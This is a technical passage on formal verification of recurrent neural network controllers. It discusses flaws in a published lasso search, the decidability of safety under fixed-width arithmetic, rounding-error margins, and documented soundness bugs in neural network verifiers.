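As printed, the lasso search of Hosseini and colleagues tracks sets of states rather than individual runs. For each step t, it computes the set of states that some run can be in at that step without having met the goal. It returns "False", meaning that the "eventually" property fails, as soon as the sets for two different steps share a state.

This test can give a wrong answer. In one three-state system, a leads to b, b leads to the goal, and the goal leads to itself. A run may start in a or b. The set at step 0 is {a, b}, and the set at step 1, with the goal removed, is {b}. Both sets contain b, so the search returns "False". But the only two runs, a → b → goal and b → goal, both reach the goal.

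The same thing happens in a recurrent network with a single ReLU unit whose state h starts anywhere from 1 to 2 and becomes ReLU(h − 1) at each step. The goal is h = 0. Every run reaches the goal within two steps, and the finite-path check can prove this. But the states 2, 1 and 0 correspond to a, b and the goal, so the printed lasso search refutes the same property at step 1.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that if a state belongs to the sets for both steps, some run visits it at both. This does not always follow, because one run may be in the state at the earlier step and a different run at the later step. The argument is correct if the system has only one possible run, but it may fail if there are several initial states or if the environment can respond in several ways.

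Requiring a single run to return to one of its own earlier states repairs the algorithm. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) defines a lasso by this condition. A mixed-integer solver can check it easily, because the encoding of a run already has unknowns for the state at every step, and the verifier only has to add the constraint that the state at step t equals the state at step t′. *Vern*, the program used in the experiments, may already do this, so the counterexample shows a fault in the printed algorithm but not necessarily in the program.

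### "Complete" and "False" as labels

Hosseini and colleagues call the lasso search complete because they take every "False" it returns to be correct. Under the strict definition, a complete search would prove every true "eventually" property and refute every false one. The lasso search never proves any, and even the repaired version fails to refute some false ones, such as the claim that the halving network with inputs of 1 eventually reaches 2. The search also fails the looser definition that Szász and colleagues use, which requires the answer "true" whenever a property is true.

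*A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) cites a theorem by Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper that if a finite-state system violates a formula of linear temporal logic, then some run that violates it is a lasso. For such systems, a deep enough search for lassos finds every violation. The paper warns that the theorem does not apply directly to systems with infinitely many states. A recurrent network has infinitely many states in exact arithmetic but finitely many in fixed-width arithmetic, where every run with constant input must eventually repeat a state.

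In the 2023 paper that preceded this framework, Hosseini and Lomuscio give an algorithm for "always" properties that returns "True" or "False". It takes the set of safe environment states, works out every action the agent could take there, and tests whether the environment can leave the set in one step. If it can't, the safe set is itself an inductive invariant, and "True" is correct for any run that starts inside it. If it can, the algorithm returns "False", but this means only that the inductive check failed, and the property may still hold.

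For example, suppose the environment's state is a number that starts at 0, doubles at every step, and is safe up to 1. The state stays at 0 forever, so the property holds. But the safe set also contains 0.6, which moves to 1.2, so the check fails and the algorithm returns "False". Hosseini and Lomuscio claim only that the algorithm is sound, which is consistent with this result, but "unknown" would be the accurate output. The 2025 version, with its growing set, proves the property at the first step because doubling 0 adds no new state.

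### Balancing a pole

Hosseini and colleagues tested the set procedure on Cart Pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The cart starts at the centre with the pole vertical. The property is that the pole's tilt always stays within a given limit and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. They trained three recurrent networks, set a maximum depth of 9 and limited each run to 10,000 seconds.

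| Recurrent units | Limit 4.5° | Limit 6° | Limit 9° | Limit 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Refuted, 2.7 s, depth 2 | Refuted, 2.3 s, depth 1 | Refuted, 2.0 s, depth 1 | Refuted, 2.3 s, depth 1 |
| 32 | Proved, 41.3 s, depth 3 | Timed out, depth 9 | No invariant, 7,571 s, depth 8 | Timed out, depth 9 |
| 16 and 16 | Proved, 9.8 s, depth 1 | Proved, 5.3 s, depth 1 | Proved, 9.3 s, depth 1 | Proved, 11.7 s, depth 2 |

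The network with two layers of 16 units passed every test, and the one with a single layer of 16 failed every test. The growing set produced the proof for the 32-unit network and the proof for the two-layer network at 18 degrees. The shrinking set produced the other three proofs. By the printed rules, the 32-unit run that ended at depth 8 without an invariant should be a refutation, because the procedure returns "unknown" only at the maximum depth.

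These results are hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. A proof that the tilt stays within 4.5 degrees also covers the looser limits, so the first result for the 32-unit network should hold for the rest of its row. The growing set does not depend on the tilt limit, so if it stopped growing at depth 3 in one run, it should have stopped there in all four.

The proofs at depth 1 are also puzzling. There, the printed procedure tests whether the set of all possible states is safe. Hosseini and colleagues give the cart's position a range from −4.8 to 4.8, so this set includes states in which the cart is far outside the permitted distance of 1. The code may use a narrower range or run its tests differently. Without an explanation, the table is weak evidence that any of these networks keeps the pole balanced forever.

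### Swinging up a pendulum

The "eventually" experiments use a pendulum that starts in an uncertain position. The controller applies a torque between −2 and 2, and the free end should eventually rise to within a given distance of height 1. The maximum depth is 20, and the time limit is the same.

| Recurrent units | Within 0.15 | Within 0.10 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 s, depth 15 | 32 s, depth 13 | 86 s, depth 19 | 183 s, depth 20 |
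| 20 | 2,156 s, depth 19 | 6,903 s, depth 20 | 5,314 s, depth 20 | 6,012 s, depth 20 |
| 10 and 10 | 8,626 s, depth 18 | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

Five of the twelve runs ended before depth 20, which should mean they gave a definite answer. Four reached the maximum depth, where the answer may be "unknown", and three timed out. Hosseini and colleagues judge that the 10-unit network performed worst. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. It cannot be used for the lasso search, because overestimated sets may overlap where the true sets do not.

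This experiment uses finite paths for proofs and the lasso search for refutations. The pendulum can start in many positions, so there are many possible runs, and a refutation is trustworthy only if the code checks that a single run returns to one of its own earlier states.

### Results about an approximate environment

Both environments move according to equations with sines and cosines, which linear constraints cannot express exactly. As with Lunar Lander, Hosseini and colleagues replaced these functions with piecewise linear approximations, so every proof and refutation applies to the simplified environment. They point out that the approximations can be as precise as the user likes. But any fixed precision leaves some error, and even a tiny error can matter over unlimited time. If the modelled cart stands still at the centre while the real one drifts by 0.0001 units per step, the modelled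 cart stays within 1 unit of the centre forever, but the real cart passes that limit just after step 10,000.

A proof about the simplified environment would also hold for the true environment if the simplified one allowed a range of next states at each step and that range always included the true next state. The framework could handle this, because it already accepts environments with several possible next states. The shrinking and growing sets would then be larger, and more of the answers might be "unknown". Hosseini and colleagues describe their replacements only as approximations and give no such range.

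## Finite precision: a decidable problem with an enormous state space

The undecidability proofs rely on hidden-state values with unlimited digits or unlimited size. A deployed network stores its hidden state in a fixed number of bits, so the state can take only finitely many values, and every long enough run repeats one. A verifier for such a network can therefore be complete over all sequence lengths, but it may have to cover sequences far longer than any computer could handle.

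### Cutting out repeated states

If the hidden state consists of n numbers of b bits each, the network has at most N = 2^(nb) states. The count n excludes the weights, which never change, and any wider temporary sums, which the program discards before the next step. Each LSTM unit counts twice because it carries two numbers from step to step. If the program always computes the same next state from the same state and input, the network is a finite-state machine.

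If such a network can reach a bad state, it can do so in fewer than N steps. Suppose a run h₀, h₁, …, h_t ends in a bad state and t is at least N. Only N states exist, so two of the run's t + 1 states must be equal, say hᵢ = hⱼ with i < j. Deleting the inputs from step i + 1 to step j gives a shorter run that ends in the same bad state. This works because the next state depends only on the current state and input, so the remaining inputs lead through the same states from hᵢ as from hⱼ. Repeating this until no state occurs twice leaves at most N states, and therefore at most N − 1 steps.

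Unrolling to a horizon of N − 1 therefore decides safety for sequences of every length, provided the encoding reproduces the rounding. For 64 units of 16 bits each, nb is 1,024 and the horizon is about 1.8 × 10^308 steps.

The same count can be used to decide "eventually" properties. If some run goes N steps without reaching the goal, it has visited N + 1 states and must have repeated one, so it can follow that loop forever and the property is false. Otherwise, every run reaches the goal within N steps and the property is true.

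Finite precision also removes the difficulty with tanh and sigmoid. On 16-bit numbers, tanh is a table with 65,536 entries, and a program can compare two entries exactly. Safety of an LSTM over unlimited time is therefore decidable in fixed-width arithmetic, without resolving Tarski's question. Some networks, such as those made of threshold units that output only 0 or 1, have finitely many states even in exact arithmetic. Bollig sets the threshold case as an exercise. A network of n such units has at most 2^n states after the first step, whatever its weights.

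### Searching without storing the graph

The obvious search starts from the initial states, follows every input, and marks each state it visits. Storing the marks in a simple array takes at least one bit of memory per possible state.

| Hidden state | Possible states | Memory for the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 number of 10 bits | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 2 numbers of 16 bits | 4.3 billion | 0.5 GB |
| 3 numbers of 16 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | 35 TB |
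| 64 threshold units | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.3 million TB |
| 64 numbers of 16 bits | 1.8 × 10^308 | 2.2 × 10^307 bytes |

Alsmann and Lange describe a program that avoids storing the marks. It guesses the input sequence symbol by symbol, computes each new state and discards the old one, so it keeps only the current state and a step counter. Real computers cannot guess, but a theorem Walter Savitch published in 1970 shows how to replace the guessing with a systematic search that at most squares the memory.

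The search checks whether state s can lead to state t within 2^k steps. Any such path has a midpoint, so the search tries every state m and checks whether s can lead to m, and m to t, within 2^(k−1) steps each. It reuses the same memory for both halves. When k reaches 0, it tries every input for one step. The checks nest nb levels deep, and each level stores about one state of nb bits, for a total of roughly (nb)² bits. For 64 units of 16 bits, that is about a million bits, or 128 kilobytes.

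The midpoint search is complete but extremely slow. Each level may try 2^1024 midpoints, with two questions for each, so the worst case involves 2^(1,025 × 1,024) one-step questions, a number with about 316,000 digits. The marking search is also complete and much faster, but it needs an impossible amount of memory.

### What is known about the complexity

Alsmann and Lange use this search to place the problem for state space models in PSPACE. They show that if a model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number accepts at least one sequence, it accepts one of length at most 2^(2Ldb). Counting that far takes only polynomially many bits if b is a constant or is written in unary. If b is written in binary, a single state can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, and the same method places the problem only in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential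 memory.

| Bit-width | Diagonal models | Time-invariant models |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | PSPACE-complete, from 6 bits | In PSPACE |
| Written in unary | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Written in binary | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The hardness for diagonal models comes from an encoding of temporal logic formulas that needs only six bits of precision, however long the formula is, so even very coarse arithmetic does not make the general problem easy. Alsmann and Lange do not know whether the gaps for time-invariant models reflect a real difference. All the results require the precision to be the same for all sequence lengths. If precision may grow with the logarithm of the length, the problem is undecidable again.

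The same hardness holds for recurrent ReLU networks whose step map has several layers. If p and q are 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − p) is "not p" and ReLU(p + q − 1) is "p and q". Each hidden unit can store one bit of a computer's memory, and the layers can compute the memory's next contents from its present ones. The numbers lie between −1 and 2, so three bits each are enough. Such a network can run any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory, so deciding whether the network reaches a bad state is PSPACE-hard. The midpoint search gives the matching upper bound when the width is constant or written in unary.

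To check an invariant, a verifier must decide whether a single step can leave a given set, which is a question about a feed-forward network in rounded arithmetic. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved that this problem is NP-complete, as it is over the real numbers, when linear inequalities define the inputs and outputs. It is in NP because a program can check a proposed input by running the network on it. To prove NP-hardness, they reuse a network that checks logical formulas and has only the parameters 0, 1/2 and 1, which almost any number format can represent.

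Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which seemed to show that rounding makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues argue that this result is widely misunderstood. They point out that its proof allows specifications that manipulate individual bits, and they attribute the extra hardness to this richer language. Their own table suggests that the way the network is given also matters. With bit-level specifications, the problem stays NP-complete if the weights are already stored in the target format, but becomes PSPACE-hard if the input is an exact network together with a bit-width written in binary.

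So for linear specifications, one step is an NP-complete question and unlimited steps are a PSPACE-complete one.

### The halving network with eight fractional bits

Suppose the halving network stores h in ten bits, as a multiple of 1/256 from 0 to just under 4. The inputs are also multiples of 1/256. At each step the program computes h/2 + x exactly and then rounds the result to a multiple of 1/256.

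It is easiest to count in units of 1/256, so that an input of 1 is 256 and the threshold 2 is 512. With every input at its maximum, the state runs through

256, 384, 448, 480, 496, 504, 508, 510, 511

without any rounding. At step 10 the exact result is 511/2 + 256 = 511.5, halfway between two representable numbers. If the program rounds ties to the even neighbour, the state becomes 512, so h is exactly 2. If it truncates, the state goes back to 511 and stays there forever. The largest h is then 511/256, or about 1.996.

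Exhaustive search settles both versions. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so smaller inputs cannot bring the state to 512 sooner than larger ones. With ties to even, the set of reachable states grows for ten steps until it contains everything from 0 to 512, and step 11 adds nothing. The search examines 513 states with 257 inputs each, or 131,841 transitions. With truncation, the set stops growing at 511 after nine steps. Both searches finish well within the general bound of 1,023 steps for ten bits. In exact arithmetic, the same search never ends.

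Threshold 2 is therefore unsafe under one rounding rule and safe under the other, with the same weights, inputs and number format. Threshold 2.1 is safe under both. The disagreement over threshold 2 persists at higher precision, because with f fractional bits the version that rounds ties to even reaches 2 at step f + 2, while the version that truncates never does.

The next state also depends on where the program rounds. From state 1 with input 1, the exact result is 1.5, which rounds to 2. If the program rounds h/2 first, the tie at 0.5 rounds to 0, and adding the input gives 1.

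Alsmann and colleagues build this into their definition of an arithmetic, which includes the set of representable numbers, a rounding mode and, for fixed point, an overflow mode. The running-total network shows why the overflow mode matters. Suppose it stores its total in eight signed bits, from −128 to 127, and receives the input 3 at every step. After 42 steps the total is 126. If the arithmetic saturates, the next total is 127 and stays there. If it wraps around, 129 becomes −127 and the ReLU turns that into 0. The weights are the same in both cases, so a verifier also needs the overflow mode as input.

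### Methods that use the finite state space

Symbolic model checking represents a set of states by a formula over their bits instead of a list. The formula "the state is at most 512" covers 513 states, and an equally short formula can cover 10^300. The verifier repeatedly computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step and stops when no new states appear. It must eventually stop because there are finitely many states, but the formulas may grow as large as the lists they replace.

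Another approach is k-induction. It has two parts:

- No run from an initial state reaches a bad state in its first k steps.
- No sequence of k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, leads to a bad state next.

Together they prove safety for every length. With k = 1, the second part is the usual invariant check on the set of all safe states.

If states 520 to 530 of the truncated halving network are bad, the check fails at k = 1, because the unreachable state 543 can move to 527. The longest sequence of good states leading to a bad one is 1023, 767, 639, 575, 543 and then 527, since every state above 512 decreases at each step. So the second part holds at k = 6. In exact arithmetic with no upper limit on h, it would not hold for any k, because a run could start high enough to take any number of steps to reach the bad states.

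Plain k-induction can also fail at every k on a finite-state network. Suppose a four-bit unsigned counter starts at 0, adds 0 or 2 at each step, and saturates at 15, and the only bad state is 9. The counter never reaches 9, but the induction step also considers unreachable states such as 7. From there, the counter can add 0 any number of times and then add 2 to reach 9, so there are safe sequences of every length that lead to a bad state. If the induction step is restricted to sequences without repeated states, the longest safe sequence leading to 9 is 1, 3, 5, 7, and the proof succeeds at k = 5.

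With this restriction k-induction is complete for every finite-state network, because any sequence of more than N states must repeat one. In practice the length of the longest non-repeating path matters. *Efficient computation of recurrence diameters* (Kroening and Strichman, 2003), cited in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), addresses how to compute this length. It can be much larger than the number of steps a search needs. In the truncated halving network, every reachable state is at most nine steps from the start, but inputs can also move the state up one unit at a time from 0 to 511, visiting all 512 reachable states without a repeat.

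In *QNNVerifier*, Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) applied k-induction to programs that implement neural networks in a given word length. Their tool translates the program into a decidable logic, uses interval analysis to find invariants, and replaces curved activation functions with discrete versions. They report that the last two steps together speed up verification by orders of magnitude. This is evidence that bit-accurate checking is workable for some network code, but it does not show how many recurrent units such checking can handle. The 20-hour SPACER runs on seven-unit recurrent networks do not show this either, because those runs used exact fractions.

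### Automata extracted from networks

Researchers have long tried to avoid the huge state space by replacing the network with a small finite automaton that behaves similarly. A model checker can verify a 30-state automaton almost instantly, but the result applies to the network only with a proof that the two are equivalent, or at least that the automaton accepts every sequence the network accepts.

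Extraction methods usually test this instead of proving it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, ran trained networks on many strings, grouped the hidden states into clusters, and treated each cluster as one state of the automaton. They kept only the more frequent transitions between clusters, then measured how often the automaton and the network agreed on a test set. A safety proof can't ignore rare transitions, because one of them may lead to a bad state. Ororbia, Xing and Liu (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found that for most types of network, extraction got worse as the grammar the network had learned became more complex.

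*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) interleaves extraction with verification. The program learns an automaton by querying the network and checks each draft against the property. If the draft violates the property, the program runs the network on the offending string. If the network also violates the property on that string, the string is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise, it exposes an error in the draft. If the draft satisfies the property, the program compares it with the network on random strings.

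They tested this on 138 properties of LSTMs trained to imitate random automata of at most 30 states, with a limit of ten minutes per property.

| Method | Properties with a violation found | Average time | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing alone | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Extract first, then verify | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Interleaved | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

The automata from the "extract first" method averaged 319 states, although no network had been trained on an automaton with more than 30, so the networks had evidently not become copies of the automata they were trained on. The interleaved method's final automata averaged 26 states, because it often found a violation while its draft automaton was still crude.

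Its "property satisfied" result is statistical. With the settings used, it means with at least 0.9995 confidence that a random string violates the property with probability below 0.0005. If random strings have an average length of 99, those with 1,000 or more symbols have a total probability of about 0.00004. A network could violate the property on every one of these long strings and still meet the guarantee, so the guarantee is a poor substitute for a proof about strings of unlimited length.

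Proving equivalence brings back the original difficulty. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton and a ReLU language model with rational weights assign the same probability to every string. In fixed-width arithmetic, equivalence can be decided by running the network and the automaton side by side and searching for a point where they disagree. This is another safety question, and if the automaton has m states, the combined system has up to m times as many states as the network.

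For some networks, the verifier can use a method that takes less computation. It assigns a box of hidden states to each state of the extracted automaton, then checks that the initial hidden states lie in the box for the automaton's starting state, that every step from a box lands in the box for the automaton's next state, and that the network and the automaton give the same answer throughout each box. If all the checks pass, the property proved for the automaton also holds for the network. The boxes together are an inductive invariant, and extracting the automaton was a way of guessing it.

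### Does undecidability matter for deployed networks?

One view is that the undecidability proof does not apply to finite-precision networks. The network in the proof stores its stack in a single number, at two bits per cell, so a 16-bit number holds only eight cells. Rounding would also break the construction. Bournez and colleagues explain that their simulation has to be exact because each pop multiplies an error by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4^k·ε after k pops. An error of 2^(−17), half a unit in the last place of a 16-bit fraction, becomes 1/2 after eight pops. Researchers who prove such results acknowledge that their models differ from practical ones. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2023), for example, lists among its limitations that practical models do not have rational weights and hidden states.

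This is correct as far as the existence of a complete verifier goes, so a developer who claims completeness over all lengths for a 16-bit network does not contradict any theorem.

The opposing view is that a bound of 10^308 steps is as useless in practice as no bound at all. The same finite-state argument makes the halting problem decidable for any program on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which has about 2^(69 billion) states, but nobody verifies software by enumerating that many states. Alsmann and Lange conclude from their results that sound and complete methods face serious obstacles even in fixed-width arithmetic, and they suggest solver encodings and incomplete procedures as practical alternatives. On Lunar Lander, the best encoding needed several minutes for step 10.

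The second view seems more accurate for networks of ordinary size, partly because of undecidability. No formula can compute, from the weights alone, a horizon that is long enough at every bit-width, so any general bound must also depend on the bit-width. If a network that simulates a Turing machine reaches a bad state in exact arithmetic, its rounded version does so at the same step, given enough bits. A horizon that worked at every bit-width would therefore also work for the exact network, for which no computable horizon exists. The halving network's horizon depends mildly on the bit-width, since each extra fractional bit delays the network's arrival at 2 by one step.

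The whole system, including the environment, also has to be finite. If a 16-bit controller steers a spacecraft modeled with real-valued position and speed, the combined system has infinitely many states even though the controller has finitely many. An environment could store the stacks of a Turing machine in two real numbers and pass the controller only their top digits. The controller would need just a few bits to choose each move, and safety would be undecidable again.

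In exact arithmetic, every checkable family of invariants misses some safe network, but fixed-width arithmetic removes this limit. A formula over nb bits can always describe the set of reachable states, so the family of all such formulas contains a proof for every safe network. For a state of two or three small numbers, a program can find that proof by brute force. For 64 units of 16 bits, the smallest formula may be too large to write down, so a verifier depends on the network having an invariant short enough to find.

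## When a proof over real numbers holds for the network that runs

Checking a network bit by bit is too expensive in most cases, so most verifiers reason about real numbers instead. Whether their proofs hold for the running program depends on rounding, and three things are easy to confuse:

- The exact network is the function over the real numbers that the weights define.
- The deployed network is the program that runs, which rounds most of its results.
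- The verifier's own calculation usually runs in floating point, so it rounds too.

Even a verifier that calculates without error can prove a statement that is true of the exact network but false of the deployed one. Rounding or a bug in the verifier can also cause it to report a false statement about the exact network.

### The halving network in single and double precision

IEEE single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2 it can store only the multiples of 2^(−23). With every input at 1, the exact state after t steps is 2 − 2^(1−t), which needs no rounding up to step 24. The state is then 2 − 2^(−23), the largest storable number below 2. Step 25 computes

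h/2 = 1 − 2^(−24)

h/2 + 1 = 2 − 2^(−24)

Single precision can store the first result exactly. The second lies halfway between 2 − 2^(−23) and 2. The default rounding rule rounds ties to the even neighbour, as in the ten-bit example, so h becomes exactly 2. It stays there as long as the inputs are 1, because 2/2 + 1 = 2.

Double precision keeps 53 digits, and the same thing happens at step 54. The table gives the distance of h from 2.

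| Step | Exact network | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2^(−23) | 2^(−23) | 2^(−23) |
| 25 | 2^(−24) | 0 | 2^(−24) |
| 53 | 2^(−52) | 0 | 2^(−52) |
| 54 | 2^(−53) | 0 | 0 |

The invariant [0, 2) correctly proves that the exact state never reaches 2, but the deployed network's state can reach 2. In single precision, for example, it does so after 25 inputs of 1. The slightly weaker statement that h never exceeds 2 is true of both networks, since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers and both formats can store 2.

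### How large a safety margin is enough

Let F be the step map, hₜ the exact state and gₜ the computed state after the same inputs. Suppose that two conditions hold for some L strictly between 0 and 1:

- For any two states h and g and any allowed input x, F(h, x) and F(g, x) are at most L times as far apart as h and g.
- Each computed step differs from the exact result of that step by at most ε.

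Write dₜ for the distance between gₜ and hₜ. One step shrinks the old distance by the factor L and adds at most ε, so dₜ ≤ L·dₜ₋₁ + ε. Starting from d₀ = 0, this gives

dₜ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)) < ε/(1 − L)

The bound is the same for every t, so if the exact network always stays at least ε/(1 − L) away from the bad states, the deployed network never enters one.

For the halving network, L is 1/2. The result of a step is never above 2, so rounding it to single precision changes it by at most 2^(−24). The total drift stays below 2^(−23), or about 0.00000012. The exact state is always more than 0.1 below 2.1, which is far more than the drift, so the proof for 2.1 also holds for the network in single precision. It would also hold in 16-bit half precision, where the drift stays below 0.001.

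The proof for 2 does not transfer, because the exact state comes arbitrarily close to 2 and leaves no margin. The rule covers the first 24 steps, where the gap is at least 2^(−23), but the deployed network reaches 2 at the next step.

With several hidden units, we can measure the distance between two hidden states by the largest difference in any one unit. ReLU never increases a difference, so L can be the largest sum of absolute weights in a row of W. If the rows are (0.5, −0.3) and (0.2, 0.4), the sums are 0.8 and 0.6, so L is 0.8 and a margin of 5ε is enough.

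Estimating ε takes more care, because ε has to cover every rounding error within a step. A standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of n products in single precision is about n × 2^(−24) times the sum of their absolute values, and it holds for any order of addition. If a unit adds 100 products whose absolute values sum to at most 10, ε is about 0.00006. With L = 0.9, a margin of about 0.0006 is enough. The bound depends on the size of the terms, so the user also needs a limit on the hidden state.

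### When the step map does not shrink distances

If L is 1, the bound on the drift is tε, which grows without limit. If L is above 1, it is ε(L^t − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially. The table uses ε = 2^(−24).

| L | Bound on the drift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | always below 0.00000012 |
| 0.9 | always below 0.0000006 |
| 1 | passes 0.1 after about 1.7 million steps |
| 1.1 | passes 0.1 at step 127 |
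| 2 | passes 0.1 at step 21 |
| 4 | passes 0.1 at step 12 |

These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel, but they can also build up steadily. The rotation network, which turns a point around the origin using the weights 3/5 and 4/5, has L = 1 for ordinary distance in the plane. Neither weight has a finite binary expansion, and single precision rounds both slightly upwards. Each step then multiplies the distance from the origin by about 1 + 2.4 × 10^(−8). After about four million steps the point passes u = 1.1 and enters the bad region, even if all the arithmetic after storing the weights is exact. The proof with the original weights showed that u never exceeds 1.

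Alsmann and colleagues call a network "dynamically quantised" if it comes with exact weights that a program then rounds to a given format. Verifying the network with the weights in the converted file avoids the error from rounding the weights, but the network still rounds at each step when it runs.

A proof can still transfer when L is 1 or more if the invariant has some room to spare. The condition is that every exact step from the invariant lands inside it and at least ε from its edge. For example, the step map

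ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − 3h))

can triple a difference, so L is 3. But its result never exceeds 1, because it subtracts a non-negative number from 1. The interval from 0 to 1.05 therefore leaves 0.05 of room at the top for rounding, and the final ReLU prevents negative results. This proves that the deployed state never reaches 1.1.

The halving network passes the same test with the interval [0, 2.05], because exact steps from this interval end at 2.025 or below. The interval [0, 2] proves the same bound of 2.1 for the exact network but leaves no margin for rounding error. A user who wants a proof about the deployed network should therefore use the verifier to find an invariant with such a margin.

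### Wrong answers from complete verifiers

Some documented failures occur because the deployed network differs from the one defined over real numbers. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on digit classifiers they had designed to be sensitive to the precision or the order of additions. Several of the verifiers, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN with branch-and-bound, are presented as complete. Every configuration missed the faulty behavior of two of the classifiers.

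One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. The fault in the second network never appeared in the eight software and hardware settings tested, though some permitted orders of addition would trigger it. All the verifiers detected the fault in a third network, whose accuracy on the same GPU rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size increased from 1 to 10.

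The experiment shows that a correct proof about the exact network does not always hold for the deployed one. It does not measure how often ordinary networks fail in this way, because the networks tested were built to fail. Szász and colleagues also prove that the interval computed by interval bound propagation contains the deployed network's output if the propagation uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of additions as the deployed program. If the hardware may add in any order, some results can fall outside that interval.

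Other wrong answers are ordinary software bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small feed-forward networks with 206 known counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find. A verifier that reports one of these cases as proved must be wrong. Three well-known tools did so:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** gave false proofs on networks with average-pooling layers. Both relied on the same package for computing bounds, which wrongly assumed that two settings of such a layer were always equal. The developers have since fixed it.
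- **The 2023 version of Marabou** gave 29 false proofs on tanh and transformer networks. Its developers suspected the interaction with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

No tool gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling. The pooling bug matters beyond pooling layers because two verifiers returned the same wrong answer, and matching answers are weaker evidence when the tools share code.

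The annual competition usually depends on such comparisons. When tools disagree, its rules require the tool that reports a violation to prove it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) count incorrect results together with missing counterexamples. The table shows six of the thirteen tools on the regular track.

| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
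|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column does not give the number of false proofs. Agate's developer, for instance, attributes the tool's figure to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. A zero does not guarantee that a tool gave no false proofs, because one goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample.

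The competition also had to decide which network a counterexample should apply to. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each proposed input through a fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample could overrule a proof only if the input and the computed output met the constraints exactly. If the output missed the constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool that proposed the input still got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had proved the property.

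The standard program uses floating point, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the question is whether the halving network can reach 2 within 25 steps. The correct answer for the exact network is "no", but a verifier that gives this answer could lose 150 points if another tool submits a sequence of 25 ones and the program computes each step in single precision, as above.

Developers are becoming more specific about what they guarantee. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's team said the tool maintains floating-point soundness. In the 2026 report, the team limited this claim to runs on a CPU.

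### What a checkable proof adds

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. A verifier can make a "safe" answer checkable too, by writing out a proof that a much simpler program can verify. For ReLU networks, the proof can go through the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs and rule out each one with a list of multipliers for its linear constraints.

For the halving network after three steps, h₃ = x₃ + x₂/2 + x₁/4. To prove that h₃ cannot be 1.8, the verifier supplies the multipliers 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the constraints x₃ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ 1. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results to get h₃ ≤ 1.75. It can do this with exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier cannot make the bound wrong.

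A proof for all lengths can be just as short. For the invariant [0, 2], the multipliers 1/2 for h ≤ 2 and 1 for x ≤ 1 prove that h/2 + x ≤ 2. The checker also confirms that the starting state 0 is in the interval and that no bad state is.

Such a certificate protects against errors in the verifier's search and arithmetic. It would also have exposed the pooling bug, but only if the checker read the network file independently. A checker that reuses the verifier's translation of the network repeats any mistake in it.

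A certificate for the network over real numbers does not cover the deployed network. Any correct checker accepts the proof that h never reaches 2, but the single-precision network reaches 2 at step 25. To cover the deployed network, the certificate has to include a bound ε on the rounding error, as in c/2 + 1 + ε ≤ c for the interval [0, c], and someone has to justify the value of ε for the actual hardware.

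Certificates do not make a verifier complete, because it still has to find the proof, which may be exponentially long. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of "safe" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Unlimited time with small perturbations

Treating rounding as a small disturbance at every step, as the margin rule does, can also make safety over unlimited time decidable. In the ε-perturbed network, the state after each step may be any point less than ε from the exact result, and this deviation can vary between steps. Blanc (2026) defines perturbed systems this way in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*. If the perturbed network is safe, so is every deployment whose error per step is below ε, regardless of the order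 in which it adds numbers.

Several definitions of "robust" build on this. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports two results:

- Fränzle (1999) calls a system robust if it is unsafe, or if its ε-perturbed version is safe for some ε > 0. Safety is decidable for robust systems whose states fill a closed and bounded region.
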